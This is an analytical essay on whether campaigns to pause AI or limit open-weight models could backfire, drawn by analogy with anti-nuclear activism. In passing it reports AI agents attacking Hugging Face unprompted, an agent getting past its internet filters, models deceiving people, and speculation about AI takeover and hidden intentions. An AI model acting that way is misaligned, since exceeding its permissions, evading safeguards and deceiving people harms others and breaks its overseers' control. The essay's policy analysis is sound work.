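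The most recent challenge, *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), names stagnant demand and competition from gas as rival explanations to over-regulation. In 1988 French reactors ran at only 61 per cent of capacity on average, so France had little reason to build more. The writer finds the three causes "easy to list, hard to rank". In the United States, applications collapsed before most of the new rules arrived, which supports this caution.

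### The four premises applied to AI

The charge against AI safety advocates needs the same four premises as the charge against environmental groups, but with a different goal. For a group that mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, they become:

| Premise | Nuclear power | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The campaign reduced something | Output from reactors | New models from careful developers, or openly published weights |
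| 2. Something worse replaced it | Coal and gas | A less careful developer, a rival state, or the same AI at a later date |
| 3. The campaign brought no equal gain | Wind and solar power that the movement helped to start | Alignment research, laws and treaties that the campaign makes possible |
| 4. The group ignored good evidence | Studies of what replaced closed reactors | No comparable studies yet |

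For AI, the first premise is still mostly a forecast. Meigs reports that more than 70 American communities moved to restrict or reject data centres in the first four months of 2026. But many residents were worried about water and electricity bills, so safety advocates were responsible for only part of the opposition. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month ban on building data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

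When Harrison assessed protests against AI in 2023, he saw few powerful political allies for a pause. By September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run three leading AI companies, had backed proposals to "pace the frontier", according to The New Republic's *Trump's Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn't Even Good for AI*. President Trump dismissed their warnings.

If campaigners did win a pause, they would probably be much more responsible for it than anti-nuclear campaigners were for most cancelled American reactors. Utilities were already losing interest in reactors, whereas AI companies still want to build AI. *The axis of US decline* (2026), an essay in a pro-growth newsletter, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that four of the largest AI companies will invest $5.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The companies' interest also makes a pause much harder to win.

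The third premise is harder to test for AI safety than for nuclear power. Researchers can estimate how much solar power Germany's subsidies brought about and how much carbon that saved. Progress in alignment has no agreed unit, so nobody can calculate how much of it would make up for a given increase in risk.

The fourth premise fails for now, since no group can cling to a position against measurements that do not exist.

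### What plays the part of coal

The argument then depends entirely on the second premise. Almost any fossil substitute for a reactor increases emissions. At the IPCC's median rates of 12 grams per kilowatt-hour for nuclear and 820 for coal, opposing a reactor raises emissions if coal replaces more than 1.5 per cent of its output, even if nothing replaces the rest.

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose that a careful developer's most advanced system would have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's system a higher probability *q*. If a campaign stops the careful developer, the rival builds its system instead with probability *r*. The campaign then reduces the risk whenever

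*r × q < p*, or in other words *r < p ÷ q*

The AI figures in this table are invented.

| Target of the opposition | Substitute | Break-even chance or share of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 12 g/kWh | Coal plant, 820 g/kWh | 1.5% |
| Reactor, 12 g/kWh | Gas plant, 490 g/kWh | 2.4% |
| Careful developer, 0.5% risk | Rival, 20% risk | 2.5% |
| Careful developer, 10% risk | Rival, 50% risk | 20% |
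| Careful developer, 10% risk | Rival, 20% risk | 50% |
| Careful developer, 10% risk | Rival, 12% risk | 83% |

This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI and assumes that the first developer to succeed settles the outcome, but it shows why people disagree about the comparison. Someone who thinks a careful company's AI is almost harmless gets nearly the same result as for reactors, and should worry about even a small chance that a more dangerous rival would replace it. Someone who puts the company's risk at 10 per cent can consistently support stopping it, even if they expect a 40 per cent chance that a rival twice as dangerous would take its place.

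**A less careful developer.** AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes a common objection to slowing down, that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones build advanced AI first. This is a serious problem for a pause by one company or a campaign that shames companies concerned about their reputation. A law binding every developer in the country avoids it.

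**A rival state.** National laws don't bind other countries. In the thread Ngo started, one contributor argued that after an American pause, laid-off staff would take their knowledge to foreign companies, and chip factories would sell those companies the capacity American ones no longer needed. Another replied that campaigners want a global pause. The first then asked why countries would agree to give up AI when they had not given up nuclear weapons.

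Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, thinks this fear is exaggerated. He thinks innovation depends on a few cities with unusually concentrated skill and capital, and when regulation crushes one of them, the work does not simply move abroad. American rules seem to have slowed nuclear research everywhere, since countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. But China and South Korea kept building after American orders stopped, so his evidence is stronger for a slowdown in inventing new designs than for one in using existing designs. He also blames regulation for a decline that was due in large part to weak demand.

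Heninger concedes that researchers can work on AI remotely and that software is easy to copy. But training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, and only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, so governments would have few firms to watch.

A rival's behaviour can also change. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by a climate campaigner, describes how many of the writer's colleagues saw China as an outright wrecker after it refused binding targets for years. China now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The essay still warns against trusting China without verification, in climate policy or in AI.

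If every country paused, nobody would take the careful developer's place, and the same kind of AI would arrive later. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* writes that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical work on alignment. The delay would help to the extent that this work can continue without new models. When asked about a worldwide ban on AI experiments until scholars had agreed on a safe plan, Ngo compared it to asking medieval theologians to discover the laws of physics without experiments. Most pauses would be less strict and would let researchers keep studying existing models.

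Each year that a nuclear reactor was delayed usually meant another year of burning coal, whereas delaying a more capable AI model mainly leaves the world as it is.

Some people think the world will turn out badly without AI. Heninger quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who sees at least a 50 per cent chance that within a century without AI "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". Alexander puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 20 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the larger one includes economic and political decline, from which countries can recover. Heninger thinks that none of the dangers Alexander lists comes close to 50 per cent. But Matthew Barnett notes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause meant to be short could last, and cites Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011.

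### Why limits on open weights are different

Heninger argues that it is much easier to prevent innovation than to stop an existing technology from spreading, because a country that copies something already knows it works. By his argument, limits on open weights are harder to enforce than a pause, because they are meant to stop the spread of a model that someone has already trained, while a pause is meant to prevent innovation.

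They are also less likely to make things worse. When a company keeps its weights private, people can usually still use the model through the company's own service. The most direct substitute for the open model is therefore a closed version of it, whose developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Replacing a reactor with coal, by contrast, substitutes a more harmful source of power.

Someone else may publish a similar model, and the climate campaigner notes that China backs open weights. If the foreign model is equally capable, the limit achieves little. The limit would increase the danger only if it pushed people towards a model with weaker safeguards, or hindered safety researchers more than criminals. In Hirschman's terms, limits on open weights are mainly vulnerable to the futility argument, and pauses to the perversity argument.

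Ngo's worry about access applies to both. Outside researchers who want to study how a model works often need its weights, and a company that keeps them private can choose who sees them. A government could require access for approved researchers, much as a pause could exempt safety experiments. Keeping weights private by mistake is easier to correct than publishing them by mistake, because a company can't recall weights it has published.

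### Where the two cases differ

Nuclear accidents have been rare, but enough have happened to estimate their frequency and cost. Jarvis and colleagues could therefore check whether the accidents that Germany's phase-out might prevent justified its cost. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past ones to count. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* reports estimates of 20 per cent, 40 per cent and "over 90%" from three people who work on the problem, though they were estimating somewhat different outcomes.

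The worst outcome from AI may also be permanent. A meltdown can make a region uninhabitable for decades, but the rest of the world carries on. If an AI system took control away from people, they might never get it back. This is a good reason to accept some delay if the delay will bring better information. Ngo objected to treating extinction as the default, because even after a takeover the future could go many ways for humans, some of them very good. That objection concerns how bad a takeover would be, not whether people could reverse it.

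The harm from coal was already familiar in the 1970s, and later studies estimated the deaths. The extra danger from a rival AI company is more speculative. A campaigner who supports an AI pause today and turns out to be wrong will have a better excuse than a group that was still trying to close working reactors in 2017.

AI may help reduce the danger it creates. AI systems can help researchers test other AI systems, as they do in Ngo's first scenario, whereas a reactor does nothing to make other reactors safer. The climate campaigner points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, which makes restraint harder to argue for in AI than it was in energy. More capable models therefore have some value to safety advocates themselves, which the break-even table leaves out. But those models could also speed up the development of more dangerous successors.

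A reader of Meigs's column raised another difference, asking whether destroying something that works is the same as stopping something whose effects nobody knows yet. A pause on new models is more like deciding in 1974 not to build a reactor than closing a working one, and the evidence about those decisions is much weaker than the evidence about closures.

A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* suggests a comparison with drug development, which may fit AI better than nuclear power does. Regulators control drug research as well as the product, and an AI model might likewise be dangerous while its developer is still training and testing it.

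### The opposite analogy

Some people who worry about AI compare its developers with the fossil fuel industry instead. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Scott Alexander (2022) asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community", whose members all went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, and that two of its biggest teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers.

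AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* attributes this closeness to a shared desire for a technological utopia and a shared belief that the best way to reach it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In its account, the two sides disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI safe. The essay compares safety researchers with "clean fossil fuel" environmentalists, who expect society to keep burning coal and oil and try to limit the damage with sulphur scrubbers and safer pipelines. Most environmentalists want to replace fossil fuels instead. The essay argues that AI needs more people like them, who would work directly on curing disease or producing abundant energy and refuse to accept that someone must build AGI.

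This is a call for another kind of work, but it doesn't describe cooperation with AI companies as a mistake. Commenters on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* go further. One blames the safety community for creating the race to build AGI, because companies that grew out of it led the field and ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into making AI more capable. The same commenter mentions a Peking University professor who had just urged China to commit fully to beating the United States. If the careful developers' success helped create the rival, critics who argue against slowing down can't treat that rival as a given.

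Gabriel Alfour, in *How to think about enemies*, reaches a similar view of the companies, using Greenpeace as an example. He calls two groups enemies if their interests conflict and neither expects a lasting compromise soon. By this definition, he argues, Greenpeace is the enemy of anyone who wants nuclear power to help with climate change, though neither evil nor stupid. He thinks supporters of nuclear power should work openly against it, within the rules, and negotiate where they can. His main evidence is a 2019 letter to Congress in which Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations promised to "vigorously oppose" what they considered corporate schemes.

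Readers objected that a joint letter mostly about fossil fuels is weak evidence of one group's priorities, and that Alfour hadn't looked into Greenpeace's reasons. He still seems to be right about Greenpeace, whose chief scientist in Britain opposed the English Greens' change of policy. His approach would have worked less well with the English and Finnish Greens, where supporters of nuclear power won by staying in their parties and persuading other members.

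In the discussion that followed, Alfour argued that people worried about AI should have treated DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as opponents. Instead they had introduced founders to investors, taken jobs at the companies and made them look responsible. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI worked on the method, which then helped make ChatGPT a success.

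That is also a charge of self-defeat, and it needs the same four premises. Alfour would have to show that the companies would have moved more slowly without this help, and that the safety work done inside them was worth less than the time lost. The example also supports Ngo's claim that nobody can cleanly separate safety research from other research, since the same method taught models to refuse some dangerous requests. And the "clean fossil fuel" approach has sometimes worked, since replacing coal with gas cuts emissions as long as little methane leaks.

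A commenter on the AI Impacts essay, which was posted on the discussion site LessWrong as *The broader fossil fuel community*, argues that if people had understood the danger at the start of the industrial revolution, they could have used fossil fuels briefly and moved on, losing a modest amount of growth. The commenter thinks AI is still much closer to that early stage. But AI is leaving that stage quickly. Meigs cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment accounted for 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

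## Whether calls to pause AI could backfire

People who argue about "a pause" in AI often have different kinds of pause in mind. The chance that a more dangerous developer replaces a careful one depends on who has to stop.

### Who would have to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted their own work for short periods in 2026, but a country can stop every developer within its borders. Senator Bernie Sanders moved in that direction when he called for a moratorium on data centres, as Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* reported in December 2025. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says a pause would buy time and show China that the offer of a treaty is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would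 resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Others want a worldwide agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to detect cheating. PauseAI, a protest group, also campaigns for an international pause. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, is narrower. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

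A pause can also apply only to developers whose models pose specified dangers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. In February of that year, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Amodei and other industry leaders mostly favour slowing AI development over stopping it. In July 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement did not ask for a slowdown, but Amodei did in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that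 companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an arrangement with China. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to the essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

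### The 2023 debate

Most of the arguments that a pause would backfire date from the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in which Ngo took part. GPT-4 was then the most capable model available. Scott Alexander, summarising the debate, distinguished several kinds of pause:

- **Simple pause:** Companies stop for a fixed time, such as the six months that an open letter had requested that March. Nobody in the debate would defend this version.
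- **Surgical pause:** The leading developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for a little less time than their lead over the nearest rival.
- **Regulatory pause:** Development stops until an agency exists that can examine new models, and then continues under its supervision.
- **Total stop:** Nobody builds more advanced AI for as long as the ban can last.

Alexander was willing to consider the surgical and regulatory versions. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed every version. She thought campaigners should be judged by the pause governments would realistically adopt, not by the treaty the campaigners had hoped for. She expected such a pause to leave out some countries and ignore hardware. David Manheim, another participant, replied that she was attacking a proposal nobody had made, because he and others wanted a pause only as a step towards lasting international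 rules.

A campaigner who asks for a treaty is not responsible for every bad law that legislators pass instead. But if the campaign makes a badly designed national pause much more likely and a treaty only slightly more likely, its effect depends mainly on the national pause.

### Leakage to less careful developers

Belrose expected a pause in Western countries to push AI development towards people who cared less about safety. Some companies would train models secretly on computers abroad. The researchers least worried about the risks would take jobs in countries without a pause, and those countries' governments would invest heavily to get ahead.

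American politicians who warn that a pause could backfire usually have China in mind. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September 2026 that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. How quickly that would happen depends on the size of the lead and on how much Chinese companies rely on American progress.

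ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the available estimates of America's lead over China in AI. The research organisation Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The lead may be two months longer, because Epoch uses public release dates and American companies often delay releasing their best models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies close roughly half of this gap through distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. They can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies pay full price, and learn from published or stolen research.

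ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead in a slowdown but probably not all of it, because Chinese companies would also slow down without new American models to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the country has a large enough advantage to slow down. He puts its advantage in computing power at nine to one, and considers that more important than a few months of research. He acknowledges that his argument could fail if, for example, China pooled its computing power while the United States could not, or American controls on chip exports broke down.

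The 16-fold estimate also gives a rough idea of how much lead American developers would lose by diverting computing power away from research. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if four doublings correspond to 13 months, each corresponds to a little over three. Developers that gave up half the computing power they use for research would therefore lose about three months. This assumes that the relationship between computing power and progress stays the same, which is doubtful if AI begins to do much of the research itself.

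### Who leads when the pause ends

A simple example shows how much depends on the rival. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and a pause lasts *P* months. During the pause the leader advances at speed *u* and the rival at speed *v*, where 1 is the normal speed of the frontier and 0 is a complete halt. Then

*lead at the end = L + (u − v) × P*

The table uses Epoch's average lead of seven months and assumes that the leader stops completely.

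| The rival during the pause | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bound, normal speed | Leader ahead by 1 month | Rival ahead by 5 months | Rival ahead by 17 months |
| Not bound, half speed | Leader ahead by 4 months | Leader ahead by 1 month | Rival ahead by 5 months |
| Bound by the same pause | Leader ahead by 7 months | Leader ahead by 7 months | Leader ahead by 7 months |

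The half-speed figure is invented, but a rival that has relied on copying should slow down as it catches up. At first it can learn from what the leader has already released, but once it draws level it has to make its own discoveries with less computing power. The first row therefore probably exaggerates China's position after a long pause. The leader would also lose less of its lead by slowing down than by halting. If it continued at half speed for a year while the rival kept its normal pace, the leader would still be a month ahead.

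If the pause also binds China, its length doesn't affect who leads. So whether China would sign a treaty and keep to it matters far more than whether it is six or nine months behind. Alexander pointed out that a government can find out at little risk by negotiating first and signing only if enough other countries agree. But how it negotiates could affect whether China agrees. Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation while keeping restrictions on the chips it can buy. Chinese experts told Qi, who writes for the state-run *Global Times*, that both sides of the American debate were really trying to contain China.

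Even a large American lead in AI may never feel large enough to allow a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If politicians respond to every increase in the lead by asking for a bigger one, fear of leakage will rule out any slowdown, whatever the evidence on Chinese AI shows.

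Leakage is a much more serious problem for a company acting alone, because its closest competitors are usually other American companies, which by Amodei's account are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used invented figures to explain why Anthropic does not stop. In the example, AI has a 20 per cent chance of turning out badly if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 40 per cent chance if another company does. Stopping therefore reduces the danger only if the chance that another company carries on is below 50 per cent, and at present it is close to 100 per cent.

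But these figures treat the other companies' progress as fixed. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic's race to set the best safety standards also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

### Overhang

Computing power and know-how can accumulate during a pause, creating an "overhang" that companies may use all at once when the pause ends. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Developers might then skip several generations of models, without time to find and fix the problems in each.

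At that rate, hardware would improve by only 15 per cent during a six-month pause and 32 per cent during a one-year pause, so hardware improvement alone is a weak objection to short pauses. The objection is stronger when investment is included, because companies are also buying far more chips. If their stock doubled each year, they would end a one-year pause with twice as many chips, and the new ones would be somewhat better value.

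In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power, and move much of it from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that limiting the research share to 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. This would leave fewer chips idle, but the overhang would remain because companies could switch the same chips back to research on the day the limit ended, so the limit would have to rise gradually.

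Overhang would not normally make dangerous AI arrive earlier either, because a sudden jump after a pause would take developers at most to where they would have been without the pause. But it would leave less time between the first signs of danger and the danger itself. Belrose gave this loss of warning time great weight because she thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe came from sudden jumps. Someone equally worried about gradual progress has more reason to accept a pause despite the shorter warning.

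Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His evidence comes largely from AI companies. If he is right, though, continuing development now risks a sudden jump in progress, as pausing does.

### Alignment research without new models

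Belrose's most original argument was that a pause would hold back alignment research. Researchers learn by trying a method, seeing how it fails and correcting it, so they need models that resemble the ones they are worried about. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in her view the theories they developed then had achieved little and had sometimes misled the field. A pause would leave them testing ideas on GPT-4, which she thought companies could already align fairly well.

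Some participants replied that the early theorists had been right about more than she acknowledged. Others doubted that a model's good behaviour proved much, because a system with different aims might behave well while people could still correct it. Alexander had asked a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty to learn from GPT-4.

Amodei now accepts much of Belrose's reasoning about 2023. He thinks a pause would have made little sense then, and compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he draws the opposite conclusion for 2026, because current models can act on their own, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. If researchers stopped building new models today, they would have a great deal to study in the existing ones.

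An incident in July 2026 weakened Belrose's claim that alignment was going well. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, though this forecast is speculative.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If he is right, the United States cannot gain enough time on its own with a lead of less than a year. His estimate therefore supports a treaty more than a long national pause.

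The time a pause provides also has to go to the right work. A comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier* on the July statement lists possibilities including much better interpretability, experienced independent auditors and stronger ways to control AI systems. All of these could progress with existing models, although the results might not apply to much more capable ones. If a pause exempts safety research, somebody has to decide which research counts, which is the problem Ngo raised. Without any exemptions, it would do the damage Belrose predicted.

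### A temporary pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed end date. They might ban it outright, keep tightening the rules until nobody could comply, or extend a short pause, as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium. Barnett thought extension was likely by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. Fear of an overhang would be another reason not to end the pause.

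His historical examples show that a short pause can turn into a long one, but often doesn't. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which involves combining genes from different organisms. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have also lasted.

Barnett worried more about how governments would enforce a long ban. He compared countries that allowed AI with tax havens, which survive because each gains so much from refusing to follow other countries' rules. He argued that as training became cheaper, more people would be able to build advanced AI, and only a worldwide police state could stop them all.

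The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the cost of training a model falls. Barnett cited an estimate from computer vision that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every nine months. If the price of computing power also halves every two and a half years, the cost of training halves about every seven months. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in under six years. If research into better methods stopped and only hardware improved, the same fall would take about 25 years.

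Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, expects a long pause to slow AI research dramatically, because money and talented people would move to other industries. He argues that regulation can hold back one technology for decades while the rest of society carries on as before. Someone in 1978 who heard that no new American nuclear plant would be started and finished until 2023 might have predicted a war or a dictatorship, but neither happened. His other examples of work held back this way include research on cooling the planet artificially and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. He admits that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after signing treaties against them.

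Nuclear power is a less reassuring example than Heninger suggests, because demand for reactors was already weak. A single successful violation might also be enough to defeat a ban on AI. Barnett made this point in reply to Alexander, who had cited California as a state that has blocked much of its housing construction without becoming a police state. A few illegal houses don't undermine a housing policy, but a US ban on AI fails if someone trains the same model in Switzerland.

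Alexander also thought a global treaty was much more likely to collapse or go unsigned than to create a dictatorship, and the record of climate treaties supports him. But he answers only the fear of dictatorship, since a pause that collapses could still do harm through leakage or an overhang.

Even if Barnett is right, a long pause would be self-defeating for a group that mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe only if the pause made an equally terrible outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship, more likely. Barnett would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he considered the arguments for such a catastrophe too abstract and too remote from the behaviour of real systems. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack are evidence about real systems, though they do not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

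### The company pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI gave campaigners and critics their first real example of a pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models intended for release, and postponed its largest planned training run. Profile's Russian-language report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* adds that smaller training runs and safety tests continued. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and monitor its models more closely. It estimates that this monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves use.

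OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got past its internet filters, the company announced a broader pause on its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic then announced a delay too. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer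 to wait 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders have struggled to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presented the delay as news, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October stock market listing documents. *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. It accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was between two stages of training anyway.

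The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much time these measures would gain. They assume that the waiting periods apply throughout the time when AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

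He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks isn't lost. The figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but this explanation is convincing.

If so, Anthropic's delay probably had little effect on AI progress and is poor evidence about leakage. Even if the delay had set the company back a full six weeks, the difference would be hard to detect in a lead that researchers measure in months. PYMNTS's headline contrasted OpenAI's August pause with an acceleration at Meta, but that doesn't show that Meta sped up because OpenAI had slowed down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped buying chips or doing research for long enough to test whether a pause would create a large overhang.

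The pauses provide more evidence about alignment research. Both companies kept models running for safety work, so a pause doesn't have to cut researchers off from the systems they study. Neither company has yet shown that the extra time led to an important advance in alignment, as opposed to better security and monitoring.

The 2026 pauses also show how a temporary pause might last longer than planned. OpenAI's August pause ended after a set period, but the length of its September pause depended on the company's confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic has likewise said it will extend its delay if its security is not good enough by January. So far these companies judge their own progress and lose money by waiting, so they have a strong incentive to resume. A government agency would not have that incentive, so Barnett's concern about open-ended pauses applies much more to a legal ban than to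 the companies' 2026 pauses.

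## Whether limits on open-weight models could backfire

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause their work in 2026 because they kept their models on their own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and altering the model, whatever the developer or a government later decides. Some AI safety advocates have therefore wanted to limit the publication of weights, and their critics say such limits would make AI more dangerous.

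### What safety groups have asked for

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for limits. It accepted that publishing software had usually done more good than harm. But it predicted that some AI models would soon be able to help people build biological weapons or attack power grids, and argued that developers should not publish those models, "at least initially". It set no fixed threshold, but recommended that developers assess each model before publishing it, including what other people might turn it into, and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough. Some campaigners took a harder line. In September 2023 Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, two months after the company had published its Llama 2 model.

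California came closest to passing a law with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm among the sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It did not ban open weights, but it required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to keep them from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Critics objected that no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener narrowed the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled, and freed developers from responsibility for versions that others had spent more than $10 million altering. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, arguing that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Its effect on open releases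 was therefore never tested.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), part of the federal Commerce Department, advised against restricting the open-weight models then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials choose specific risks to monitor and decide in advance what level of each would justify action.

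Most proposals since then have favoured testing over bans. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie a model's openness to how safe its developer has shown it to be. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for open models more capable than the best closed ones.

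Other policies would stop open models as a side effect. MIRI's draft treaty would limit the size of training runs, so nobody could legally train a model above the limit, and there would be none to publish. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander says most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, and that he knows of none that makes opposing them central to its work.

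The pressure for restrictions that summer came mainly from officials worried about China. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reports followed that the US government might ban American companies from using such models. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta, Palantir and other technology companies published a letter defending open weights a week after the release, and that Nvidia's chief executive promoted the letter. OpenAI and Google signed it later.

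Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that the company just wanted to ban everything that made open models good.

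Masnick's complaint has some merit, because a strict enough test would in effect ban open models. Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Nearly all the leading open models would then fail a test that rejects any model that can hack and whose developer can't monitor its users. Many would pass if the test rejected only models that add substantially to what criminals can already do. Safety groups that call for testing should specify which standard they want.

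### Turning to foreign models

If one country limits open models, its companies and researchers may download foreign ones instead. This leakage happens much faster than leakage under a national pause, because the foreign models already exist and downloading one takes hours.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest library of open models, in the latest year studied, and American developers for just under 16 per cent. China overtook the United States without any American limit on publication, so these figures can't show what a limit would do, but they do show that users are willing to switch. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the popularity of Chinese models mainly to their price, and to American companies releasing open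 models too irregularly for developers to plan around.

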